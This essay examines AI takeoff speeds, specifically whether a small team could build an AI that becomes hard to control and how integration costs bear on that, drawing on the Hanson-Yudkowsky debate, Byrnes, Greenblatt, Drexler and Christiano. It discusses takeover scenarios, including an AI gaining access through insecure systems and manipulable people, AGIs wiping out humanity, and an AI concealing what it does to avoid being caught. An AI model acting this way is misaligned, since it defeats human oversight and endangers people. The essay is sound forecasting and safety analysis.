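# Can a few developers build an AI that becomes hard to control? Team size, integration costs and the speed of takeoff

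## What the question is and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The forecaster Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines "cognitive" broadly, to include any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the worker's brain. A plumber's cognitive tasks therefore include looking at the leak, choosing a repair and deciding from second to second what to do next.

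Nobody knows how an AI that is hard to control would first arrive, but people who worry about AI have long discussed one scenario. A few developers build the first AGI, and its abilities grow quickly with little outside help. It begins to act through many real systems, including company networks, banks, laboratories and people who take instructions by email. By the time anyone wants to stop it, nobody can easily do so. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes recalls that such scenarios were common a decade or two ago, above all in the work of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the typical version, a small team's system goes quickly from "unimpressive" to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all fields. That jump is nicknamed "foom".

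The opposing view is that connecting an AI to banks, factories and government offices may take far more work, mostly dull, than a small team can do. If so, a dangerous AI would gain power slowly and visibly, because thousands of other people would be doing the connecting.

### Four claims in one story

It is easy to argue at cross purposes here, because the story contains four claims that hang together only loosely:

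1. A few people are enough to build the system.
2. Connecting it to many other systems is cheap.
3. It can become hard to control, in the sense that its developers or the authorities cannot reliably correct, contain or switch it off at acceptable cost.
4. All of this happens fast.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and doubt the rest. Six people might build an AGI and then wait ten years while hospitals and banks decide whether to let it into their systems. Or a company with thousands of staff might build one that connects itself to everything within a month, in which case a small team would not be the important factor.

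Under the definition of control used here, an AI can be hard to control because shutting it down would do too much damage. If an AI runs a country's card payment network, the operators can always cut the power, but they may decide not to because every card in the country would stop working. The AI is then hard to control even if it has done nothing clever. In that case, more connections make an AI more dangerous. But each connection also brings in people who look at what the AI does, and one with few connections may go unnoticed for longer. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

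### What it takes to connect an AI to a business

Suppose the developers succeed in building a proof-of-concept AGI, a first system that shows general ability when they use it themselves but is not yet connected to the systems the world runs on. How far would it be from running anything?

Billing is a good small example. Given the customer's name, the goods, the price and the tax rate, an AI might write an invoice that any bookkeeper would accept. To run a firm's billing, it has to find those facts itself. The prices are in a database, and half the discounts are in the sales staff's emails. The AI needs permission to read both and to post entries in the ledger, and the auditor may want a named person to approve those entries. Some customers accept invoices only through their own purchasing websites, each with a different form. Some pay twice, or pay half and dispute the rest. The tax rate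 changes in January, and a file format in the accounting software changes in March. If the firm sends 2,000 invoices a month and the AI gets 99 in 100 right, somebody still has to find the twenty wrong ones every month.

Each of those points of contact is an interface, meaning any point where an AI system exchanges information or commands with a program, database, machine, organisation or person. Integration is the work of making the AI act reliably through an interface, including the data, permissions, testing, exceptions and upkeep. Integration cost is the human and machine effort this takes. Where possible, the natural unit is the person-year, the work one person does in one year. For example, two clerks and a programmer who spend four months on the billing system have spent one person-year.

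The economist Robin Hanson described the general pattern in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001). A small piece of software is cheap to use and copy but expensive to adapt, because it depends so heavily on its context. Knowledge in people's heads is expensive to use, but it is valuable because the broad common sense behind it lets people adapt. An AGI would by definition have a good deal of that common sense, and much of the dispute is about how much of the integration cost this would remove. Common sense would help an AGI deal with a customer who pays only half of a bill, for example, but the AGI would still need the firm to issue it a password.

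Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* counts an AI as able to "readily perform" a task only if the necessary engineering and changes of routine would be profitable and an organisation that made them a priority could finish them within a year. By that definition, the AI above can readily write invoices but may still be some way from readily doing the billing.

### Ability and impact

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelming, but people often confuse two senses of the word. Capability takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to greatly superhuman ability, whether or not people use it widely. Impact takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the economy and society go from modest to transformative. Davidson uses "transformative" to mean a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, with economic growth perhaps ten times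 faster than before.

To measure capability, Davidson mostly counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. To measure impact, Davidson counts the years between 5% and 20% annual growth in GDP, the total output of the economy. Even the capability measure includes some integration, since a task counts only if a year of adjustment would be enough to automate it. Using that measure in a forecast therefore means assuming an answer to part of the argument about integration.

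AI's impact can take off more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Regulators and cautious buyers might hold back a very capable AI for decades, so that its impact trails far behind. Or advanced systems might be easier to adopt than crude ones, so that delays shrink as capabilities grow and the effects arrive quickly. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned AGI, one whose aims are not those its developers intended, suddenly takes power by force. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar argument from Yudkowsky, that the world could end before self-driving cars go on sale to ordinary drivers, because only the cars need government approval.

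A developer can also use its own system inside the company, before or without a public release. This internal deployment needs few new interfaces, because the company owns the computers and grants the permissions. It matters most if the system helps build its successor. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term broadly, from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it. A company could get some way into this process without any unusual change in GDP figures.

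The argument from integration costs bears much more directly on an AI's impact than on its ability. Hospitals that take ten years to adopt an AI do not slow down the laboratory that is improving it, except perhaps by sending it less money. Inferring slow danger from slow integration requires a further premise, that a system must have many connections before it can do great harm.

### The debate of 2008

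Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about most of this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Team size was at issue from the first day. On 12 November Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff use their tools to improve their tools and keep the best results to themselves until they can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The next day, Hanson compared UberTool with Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart intended to use computer tools to build better computer tools, but within a few years the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed, having displaced hardly anything. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need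 thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own way of thinking would be different.

On 16 November Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others. One was lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Where quality depends on a handful of crucial choices, whoever gets them right can be far ahead. Another was interdependence. When firms need inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers gain too. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and suggested additions, many of which Hanson adopted. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that the title should have been about local versus global takeoff. A local takeoff is one in which a single project pulls far ahead of everyone else. The two agreed to a surprising extent on what the answer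 would depend on, but disagreed about what AI would be like.

On 27 November Yudkowsky pointed out that someone in Engelbart's position still depends on the wider economy. However good the software, they have to buy chips from Intel and electricity from the power company, and can't improve either from inside the project. The more a group does for itself, the better its chance of running away from the rest. The same day, Hanson posted extracts from the essay *Dreams of Autarky* ("autarky" means self-sufficiency), which sets two conditions for a local runaway. Progress in the field must depend only on advances that a small group can keep producing at will, and great progress in that field alone must be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that no technology had yet met these conditions.

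One of these conditions is about supply, meaning what the project needs from everybody else, including chips, power and ideas. The other is about reach, meaning what the finished system can do to everybody else, which interfaces affect. Later arguments about integration are mostly about reach, though supply matters again as soon as the AI needs more computers.

Speed was a less stubborn disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky than locality. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to the word "local". On 10 December Hanson summed up the opposing claim as a single AI that grows within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied the next day that the core argument did not depend on a week and would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the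 world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard-of. In that exchange, the exact length of the rise matters less than whether outsiders notice in time to act.

The two met again for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Dai and Crowley date it to June 2011 in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki entry that shares the book's title. At the debate, Hanson described the scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement". He granted that it had a small chance of coming true and that somebody ought to be working on it, but the two disagreed about how likely it was.

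Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has moved much faster than brain copying, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The point about team size doesn't depend on that expectation, and others have argued for a gradual takeoff without it. The best known is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he also gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

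### The question in late 2026

As of December 2026, much of the scenario is no longer hypothetical. Strong general models exist, and so far large companies, rather than a few people in a basement, have built the leading ones. These models already act as agents, which means that they pursue a goal through many steps, using other software as they go. It is still unclear whether a small group, perhaps inside one of those companies, could turn such a system into something nobody can stop, or whether the work of connecting it to other systems would hold it back.

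Yudkowsky's side thinks a few deep ideas are enough to build a hard-to-control AI, so a few people could do it. Hanson's side thinks capable AI needs many contributors and enters the world gradually, one use at a time. A third view is that integrating AI into the world is an enormous job, as Hanson says, but that people won't have to do most of it, because an AI worth integrating may well be able to do the work itself.

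These views differ on four questions, all at least partly factual. How many people does it take to build a leading system? Does the work of integration grow in proportion to the number of systems, faster because each new connection disturbs the old ones, or more slowly because earlier work can be reused? How much of that work can AI do itself? And how many connections does a system need before it becomes hard to control? Someone who thinks two or three are enough can agree with Hanson on nearly everything else and still be worried.

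## The view that a small team is enough

Yudkowsky's case for the small team starts from a guess about how much is left to discover. At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science alongside a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which contains a deep idea about cause and effect. The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* records Yudkowsky's estimate that building a mind would take about ten more ideas of that size, "definitely not one, not a thousand, probably not a hundred either". Yudkowsky admitted that this was closer to intuition than to measurement.

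If ten ideas are enough, a project mostly needs talent. Yudkowsky thought the job was to find bright enough researchers, bring them together and spare them from writing progress reports for funders. Extra staff and computers would matter much less. Working in a basement, such a team would combine its own discoveries with published ones to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

Yudkowsky backed the guess with biology. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information. He took at least 90% of that to be junk, and the remaining genes have to specify the whole body, so the brain's design must be simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and the five million years since the two lines split left little time to evolve new machinery. Yet chimpanzees don't do science, so a small change in design can apparently make a huge difference.

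The argument from DNA is weaker than it looks, because a short design may still take a very long time to work out. One reader of the transcript pointed out that a megabyte containing a thousand deep ideas would be far harder to understand than a vast parts list containing ten.

In a December 2008 post, Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that one or two insights might be enough, partly because of speed. A processor runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. A mind that worked like ours but a million times faster would live through a year every 31 seconds.

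In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) reports the audience's votes on whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control much more of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it.

### Why such a mind would need no partners

For a small team to be enough, it must find the ideas, and its AI must also get ahead without help from the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky gave three reasons to expect that the AI would do this in one of the 2008 posts he exchanged with Hanson.

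Human skills depend on a lot of shared mental machinery, much as making toasters and making light bulbs depend on many of the same parts of an economy. An AI that could do biology research as a person does would need most of that machinery, so it could learn many other jobs too.

AIs of different designs would also struggle to exchange what they had learned. If two of them see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and from then on they in effect think in different languages. It would be easier for each to learn from the raw data than from the other AI. Any improvements would then stay inside the project that made them.

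People would also make poor partners for a much faster mind. Yudkowsky listed the drawbacks of employing a stranger: training them, supervising them, checking their results and not being able to trust them. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than we do would be unlikely to spend a year of its own time explaining an idea to someone whose answer would be slow and probably wrong.

The argument about exchanging knowledge has held up poorly. It rested on the state of the field in 2008, when nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program, and Yudkowsky said that the conclusion would hold unless this changed drastically. It has changed, since developers now download trained models to build on and train new ones on the answers of stronger models. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, notes that companies copy reasoning skills this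 way whenever they can, although copying can't take them past the best existing model. The toaster argument has held up better, because the leading models of 2026 are general systems and companies use the same model for law, programming and biology.

### Byrnes's argument, step by step

The fullest recent defence of the view that a small team is enough is *Foom & Doom 1*, published in 2025, when most people in the field regarded the basement scenario as quaint. Its author, Steven Byrnes, works on the safety of possible future AI built on the same principles as the brain. Byrnes sets aside large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, which get most of their ability by learning to imitate human text. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never become superintelligent and expects a different basic approach to AI to replace them.

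The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is the evidence that such an approach exists. It consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from experience. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome. It evolved on the African savannah, and people later used it, without any redesign, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains to be discovered.

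Byrnes guesses, based on a view of what the brain computes, that human-level AI would need roughly the computing power of one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, both to run and to train. That is about a thousandth of the computing used to train an LLM in 2022. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, Nvidia chips made for data centres, and to train a system from scratch to adult human level in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that. A less extreme estimate, from one commenter, put the computing a brain does in a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost around $200,000 at the time, still within reach of a small company.

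Byrnes's boldest claim is that once the new approach does anything that looks impressive and clearly relevant to AGI, 0 to 30 person-years of further research would take it to superintelligence. LLMs improve quickly at first by imitating people, then level off near what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, and it would attract little attention until it did things LLMs can't. By then most of the hard problems would be solved. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It is hard to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but making it far better than any human then takes little extra work.

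The 30 person-years cover only the final stage of the work. Byrnes acknowledges that reaching the start of that stage will be difficult, and that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars on it. His forecast is compatible with thousands of researchers publishing their ideas for another twenty years before a few people put the final pieces together. Hanson's point that tools need many contributors could be true of all that earlier work without preventing a small team from building a hard-to-control AI at the end.

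Byrnes expects AI to go from being relevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week. A cautious group with a big lead and well-kept secrets might slow this down, but by months at best.

This would happen with little or no deployment beforehand. The developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for more chips, and an engineer would do better to spend a month improving the next version than turning the current one into a product. Some developers might also hold back from deployment for safety reasons. Byrnes doubts there would be much internal deployment either, and expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers are still testing.

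None of this requires recursive self-improvement, and here Byrnes parts company with Yudkowsky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Most forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think optimisation power will grow explosively as AIs join the research. Byrnes instead thinks recalcitrance will be low, so that even a constant effort by a few people would produce a sudden jump in the system's capability.

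Much depends on the final stretch of development being short. The cortex is good evidence that a powerful algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is useless until nearly complete. Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself, so the brain might embody twenty innovations that researchers would find one at a time, with a somewhat smarter AI after each. Byrnes answered that a half-finished version would do nothing LLMs can't already do, so it would still count as "seemingly irrelevant". That is consistent, but it means that outsiders could watch the approach improve for years and learn little about how close it was to completion.

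### Thirty person-years or a million and a half

Byrnes contrasts the figure of 30 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In the scenario's October 2027, a company runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking at 57 times human speed. Byrnes worked out what that amounts to:

330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years of research in one month

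That month contains about 52,000 times as much labour as Byrnes's upper figure for the whole period. Byrnes wondered what all those researchers could be doing.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the sum overstates the useful work, since 330,000 researchers get in each other's way. If they achieve only as much as 100 researchers who each work 50 times faster still, they do about as much in the month as 100 people working for 250 years, or roughly 24,000 person-years. Computing power for experiments would also limit them, because they get only a month's worth of it however fast they think. They spend their time planning and interpreting experiments and following up theories, many of which lead nowhere.

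Even after this discount, the month comes to around 800 times Byrnes's figure. Part of the gap is because the two forecasts describe different work. In the scenario, AIs improve on today's methods by running an enormous number of experiments, while Byrnes imagines someone finding a much better method and then tidying it up. The same author guessed that it would really take at least thousands of person-years, and placed Byrnes's picture at about the fastest 5% of possibilities.

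The figure of 30 person-years isn't very firm. In the exchange about *AI 2027*, shortly before the essay came out, Byrnes wrote of "dozens or hundreds" of person-years. Fifteen people can do 30 person-years of work in two years, but 300 person-years in the same time would take 150 people, which is a medium-sized company with a good chance of leaks.

### Does anyone need to do the integration?

Byrnes sets out three views of how AI will enter a new line of work, such as industrial design. Many economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to fit the AI to the job. People who expect LLMs to become AGI think that other AIs will do that work. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, because one AGI design could learn new jobs on its own, as humans do. The world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and any of them who wants to become an industrial designer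 can just figure out how. People also get better at operating a new remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without anyone having to breed a new kind of human for the task.

This is a good argument against the idea that every job needs its own engineering project. Some integration work would remain, though, as it does for a talented human designer starting at a furniture factory. The designer's brain needs no modification, but somebody has to create an account that opens the drawings and say which of them the designer may change. The foreman knows that the older press cuts a millimetre wide, but has never written this down. And the firm won't let a newcomer send designs straight to the machines until a colleague has checked the first few.

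A fast learner would shorten some of this. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that knows nothing about cryptocurrency, spends a day reading and trying out code, and ends up ahead of every human expert. That works where somebody has written the knowledge down or where the AI can experiment by itself. It has to ask the foreman about anything only the foreman knows, and the foreman answers at human speed. Trust takes time as well. The difficulties Yudkowsky listed for an AI employing people (training, watching, checking, lack of trust) apply just as much to a firm employing an AI. The AI's big advantage over a human recruit is that once one copy has learned about the press and earned the firm's confidence, the firm can start a hundred more that know the same things.

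Byrnes's argument removes much of the engineering work of integrating an AI, but leaves the need for permissions, unwritten knowledge and trust. That need may not make his superintelligence any safer, because an AI seeking power could gain access to systems without their owners' trust. It could exploit what Byrnes calls "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or closed off, such as poorly secured computers and people who are easy to manipulate.

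A lack of unwritten knowledge could hinder even a hostile AI at a later stage. Byrnes believes that AGIs could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves after very little preparation. They would have to keep power stations and chip factories running without the people who know the quirks of each machine. Byrnes answers that there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, which could work such things out. They might, but this is a far larger claim than that an AGI could learn to operate a robot in an afternoon.

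### Greenblatt's three per cent

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied below Byrnes's essay. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips will build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. Greenblatt was assuming that no larger group gets to powerful AI first and that other developers aren't deliberately holding back, for instance because governments have told them to. Greenblatt added that an actual forecast might be slightly higher, out of deference to people who think this outcome is more likely.

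Greenblatt's 3% estimate applies to a two-week limit, while Byrnes allows up to two years, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that Byrnes is right. A team that took eight months would fit Byrnes's essay but exceed Greenblatt's limit. Greenblatt gave higher odds to the broader possibility of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% at any time before wildly superhuman AI.

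Greenblatt also thought that events had already counted mildly against the small-team view. People who expect gradual progress predicted that early AI would attract massive investment, and it did. The basement story gives no particular reason to expect such investment, and Yudkowsky had predicted little economic effect beforehand. Greenblatt judged the investment about twice as likely if progress is gradual as if the basement story is true. That evidence would move someone who started at 10% for the basement story to about 5% (odds of 1:9 become 1:18), and someone who started at 90% to about 82% (9:1 becomes 4.5:1).

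Even 2 to 1 may count too heavily against Byrnes, though not against Yudkowsky. Byrnes thinks LLMs are useful and will spread everywhere, but that something else will overtake them. Heavy investment in LLMs is also roughly what one would expect if he is right.

Greenblatt also objects that new technologies usually work badly before they work well, and that developers could combine an early brain-like system with LLMs, which would smooth the transition. The core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to develop. Greenblatt also expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with a large cluster will be able to train a system that automates much of AI research. Byrnes replied that mixing in LLM-style imitation would hold a brain-like system back. In response to the general case for gradual progress,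 Byrnes said that nobody has named an ingredient slow enough to make progress gradual.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also interpret AlphaZero differently. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more computing. Byrnes's system needs ten H100s and two weeks to reach human level. If the same range held for it, going far beyond the best human would take about 60 weeks on the same chips at the low figure, which is still within two years. At the high figure, it would take more than eleven years, or 3,000 chips to finish in two weeks, and few small teams are likely to have that many.

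### Language models after 2025

Byrnes's essay puts LLMs in the same class as search engines and programming software, helpful to whoever finds the new approach but nothing like a researcher. That was easier to believe in 2025. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) lists several results since then, although it expresses doubt that AI matches experienced mathematicians. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July Anthropic published two AI-derived results in codebreaking, and in August OpenAI published ten more mathematical results.

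Byrnes's essay cites the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. Nobody had proved this famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, despite a million-dollar prize. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that an Anthropic model made progress on a related problem in August 2026. Search engines don't produce results like these, and "productivity tool" no longer seems a fair description for such models.

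Byrnes had not changed his position by the summer of 2026. In June he withdrew the word "plateau" from an older essay about LLMs, explaining that they might keep improving at some things for ever, as chess programs do, and still lack abilities that matter more. In comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he wrote that mathematicians who study an AI's proof can soon fit it into ideas they already have. AlphaZero, by contrast, built a whole new body of knowledge about Go in three days. Byrnes still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever", though he offered this as an opinion and did not argue for it there.

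Others think the gap is closing. A commenter on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* pointed to work that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026 on updating a language model almost instantly from a document. If methods like that mature, a model could keep what it learns on the job. Byrnes's other test, whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help, may be more useful, since people will always argue about whether an idea is "really new".

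If LLMs turn out to be capable researchers, Byrnes could still be right about the algorithm and the speed, but a large company would probably find the new approach before a small team, because it could run more copies. Byrnes says he doesn't much care whether humans or LLMs find it, since the danger begins afterwards. Combined, the two forecasts give a faster takeoff than either does alone. The AI researchers in *AI 2027* would get through Byrnes's 30 person-years in under a minute, or in about an hour after the discount for getting in each other's way. The training runs, at a couple of weeks each, would then take up nearly all of the time.

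## The view that capable AI needs many contributors and gradual deployment

Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take about ten more deep ideas. Hanson thinks intelligence has far more parts than that, nearly all of them small. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he said that intelligence could be simple if it had ten pieces, each of which would be big, but not if it has 100,000. A team may leap ahead of everyone else by finding one of ten pieces, but it would gain almost nothing by finding one of 100,000.

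Hanson's reason is that most tools, nearly everywhere, have narrow uses. Most of what people learn at school or on the job is useful for a few specific things, and so is most of what gives one company or country an edge over another. The few very general tools account for only a small part of the total value. Hanson suspects that people expect intelligence to be different because they picture a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have had a handful of mental powers that others lacked.

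Hanson explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees in the same way. Humans gained the ability to watch others, copy them and tell them things, so discoveries accumulated. Without those accumulated discoveries, a single human isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. On this account, a few modest improvements to the brain started the process, and most of our ability comes from content that other people have added since.

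LLMs partly support this view. They learned from the accumulated writing of millions of people, but one general method was used to learn all of it. The developers didn't have to produce that writing themselves, so most of the contributors were outside the team.

### How lumpy progress is

Lumpiness affects how much warning the world gets. Suppose AGI needs a single discovery that could come at any time, and the average wait is 200 years. Then there is about a 1 in 200 chance of it next year, and no way to tell whether next year is the one. Now suppose it needs *n* smaller discoveries, one after another, each with an average wait of 200 ÷ *n* years. The total still averages 200 years, but lucky and unlucky waits partly cancel out, so the typical error (the standard deviation) shrinks:

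typical error = 200 ÷ √*n* years

The typical error falls from 200 years with one discovery to 20 years with a hundred. Hanson, who used the 200-year example in the interview, put the error in the smooth case at about 10% either way, which corresponds to a hundred discoveries.

The 200 years was an illustration, but Hanson did think in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks far too long. Progress could still come in small steps rather than large lumps, though, because a thousand small steps can happen quickly when enough people and money go into them.

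Hanson's main evidence is citations. If citations measure an idea's importance, most ideas matter a little. The most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The pattern is about the same in every field, including mathematics. Hanson also mentions a record of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total improvement. He accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a big jump, but thinks the previous 70 years of computing contain others like it.

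The citation evidence is weaker than it looks. Mathematics has a few extremely powerful results, so if its citations follow the same pattern as those in other fields, researchers may spread their citations the same way whatever the size of the advances. The best paper of the year may get the most citations whether it is two or a thousand times as important as the next. Locomotives are better evidence because engineers measured speed and efficiency directly, but they are only one technology. Hanson says he would reconsider if someone found single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important architectural differences between human and ape brains.

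### Engelbart's small team

Hanson's test case was Engelbart's team, which invented the mouse. Engelbart had published his plan in 1962 and already understood in detail what the tools would look like. Hanson thought that if any small group could pull ahead of the world by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. Yet the tools didn't make the team dramatically better even at making tools. Hanson doubted that travelling through time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because the demonstration would have left out the thousands of small insights behind the software.

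Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't help with the part of the work that mattered. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but the writer still has to think of the sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into dealing with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%. The new tools would then hardly help people design the next ones. Yudkowsky compared this to running a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into instructions for a machine, on its own code. The compiler may become 50% faster the first time, but repeating the process won't make it any faster.

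Suppose a team's tools make it 50% more productive, and this leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Altogether the team is 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67 times as productive, which is little use against a world with a thousand times as many brains. The team also gets most of its progress from outside:

overall gain = share of progress made in-house × gain in in-house productivity

A 50% gain in the team's productivity speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5% if the team produces 1% of the progress it uses, but by 25% if it produces half.

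Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to do the thinking itself would keep raising the in-house share by taking over outside engineers' work. In the 2008 posts, he and Hanson discussed this as "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. Yudkowsky thought recursivity explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson didn't see why AIs would have more of this advantage than a team of people with tools.

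Yudkowsky's answer seems right, since the failure of a better word processor is poor evidence about a machine that does research. But the same reasoning counts against a small team whose AI falls short of that. If the AI speeds up the programmers while chips, data and most new ideas still come from elsewhere, the team is in much the same position as Engelbart's. Computers later helped engineers design better computers, but the whole industry shared the benefit.

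### Ability as a collection of services

If AI's abilities come from many tools, companies might sell those tools one at a time. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI by the services it performs for people rather than by analogy with a mind. A translation service, for example, could become far better than any human translator without having any aims beyond translating. In this account, companies keep adding services, including the service of developing new ones, until the collection can do whatever anyone asks. General intelligence then belongs to the whole system of research and development, and agents are one of its products.

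Drexler thinks a self-modifying agent would probably emerge in a world that already had superhuman services, so its owners couldn't surprise everyone else the way a basement team might. He doesn't claim this makes the world safe, since criminals could use the services too, and some services could help people build dangerous agents.

Adding services one at a time can still be fast, because AI research also consists of tasks that services can increasingly automate. Drexler expects this to produce accelerating improvement, spread across many systems. His argument is therefore much stronger against a local takeoff than against a fast one.

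One part of Drexler's forecast, that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value" over services, has held up poorly. The leading models of 2026 are general systems that people use as agents. A company can restrict such a model to one job, though, so the services approach is still useful as advice about how to use AI.

A collection of services could also produce a jump, if the whole were worth much more than its parts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a PhD student in AI safety at Berkeley, thought sudden jumps extremely unlikely, because AI had advanced through an accumulation of tricks and computing power, and rich organisations were already spending billions on computing. Gleave thought the most likely cause of a jump would be someone combining many narrow systems into a whole far stronger than half of them would be, but doubted this would happen, because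 people can usually do whatever the AI can't. A firm with nine of the ten systems it needs can hire somebody for the tenth job and get most of the benefit early.

That argument applies better to usefulness than to speed. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour and an AI a minute. If eight steps are already automated, automating the ninth cuts the total from 128 minutes to 69. Automating the tenth cuts it to 10, and the job no longer has to wait for a person to be available. It also removes the last person who would have noticed something odd during the work. So automating the last step can make the job much faster even when automating the earlier steps has already saved most of the time.

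Gleave thought progress could be fast even without jumps. He thought it plausible that world output would double within six months before it had ever doubled within 24 months, although he leaned towards something slower.

### The slightly worse version

Gleave also expected developers to train slightly less capable systems before any impressive one. Christiano's case for gradual progress rests on a similar idea. According to Astral Codex Ten, he took over the gradualist side from Hanson with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. The essay argues that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power. Whoever built the incredibly intelligent one would then have only a small lead in a world that similar systems had already changed.

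Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument at length in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that there is always some earlier version if one looks hard enough, but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, they had a pile of uranium that could almost sustain one, but it was useless as a power source. A system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights needn't have 95% of the ability. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, because it would get caught if it didn't, but one that can hide everything may misbehave. In that case the earlier version would falsely reassure people.

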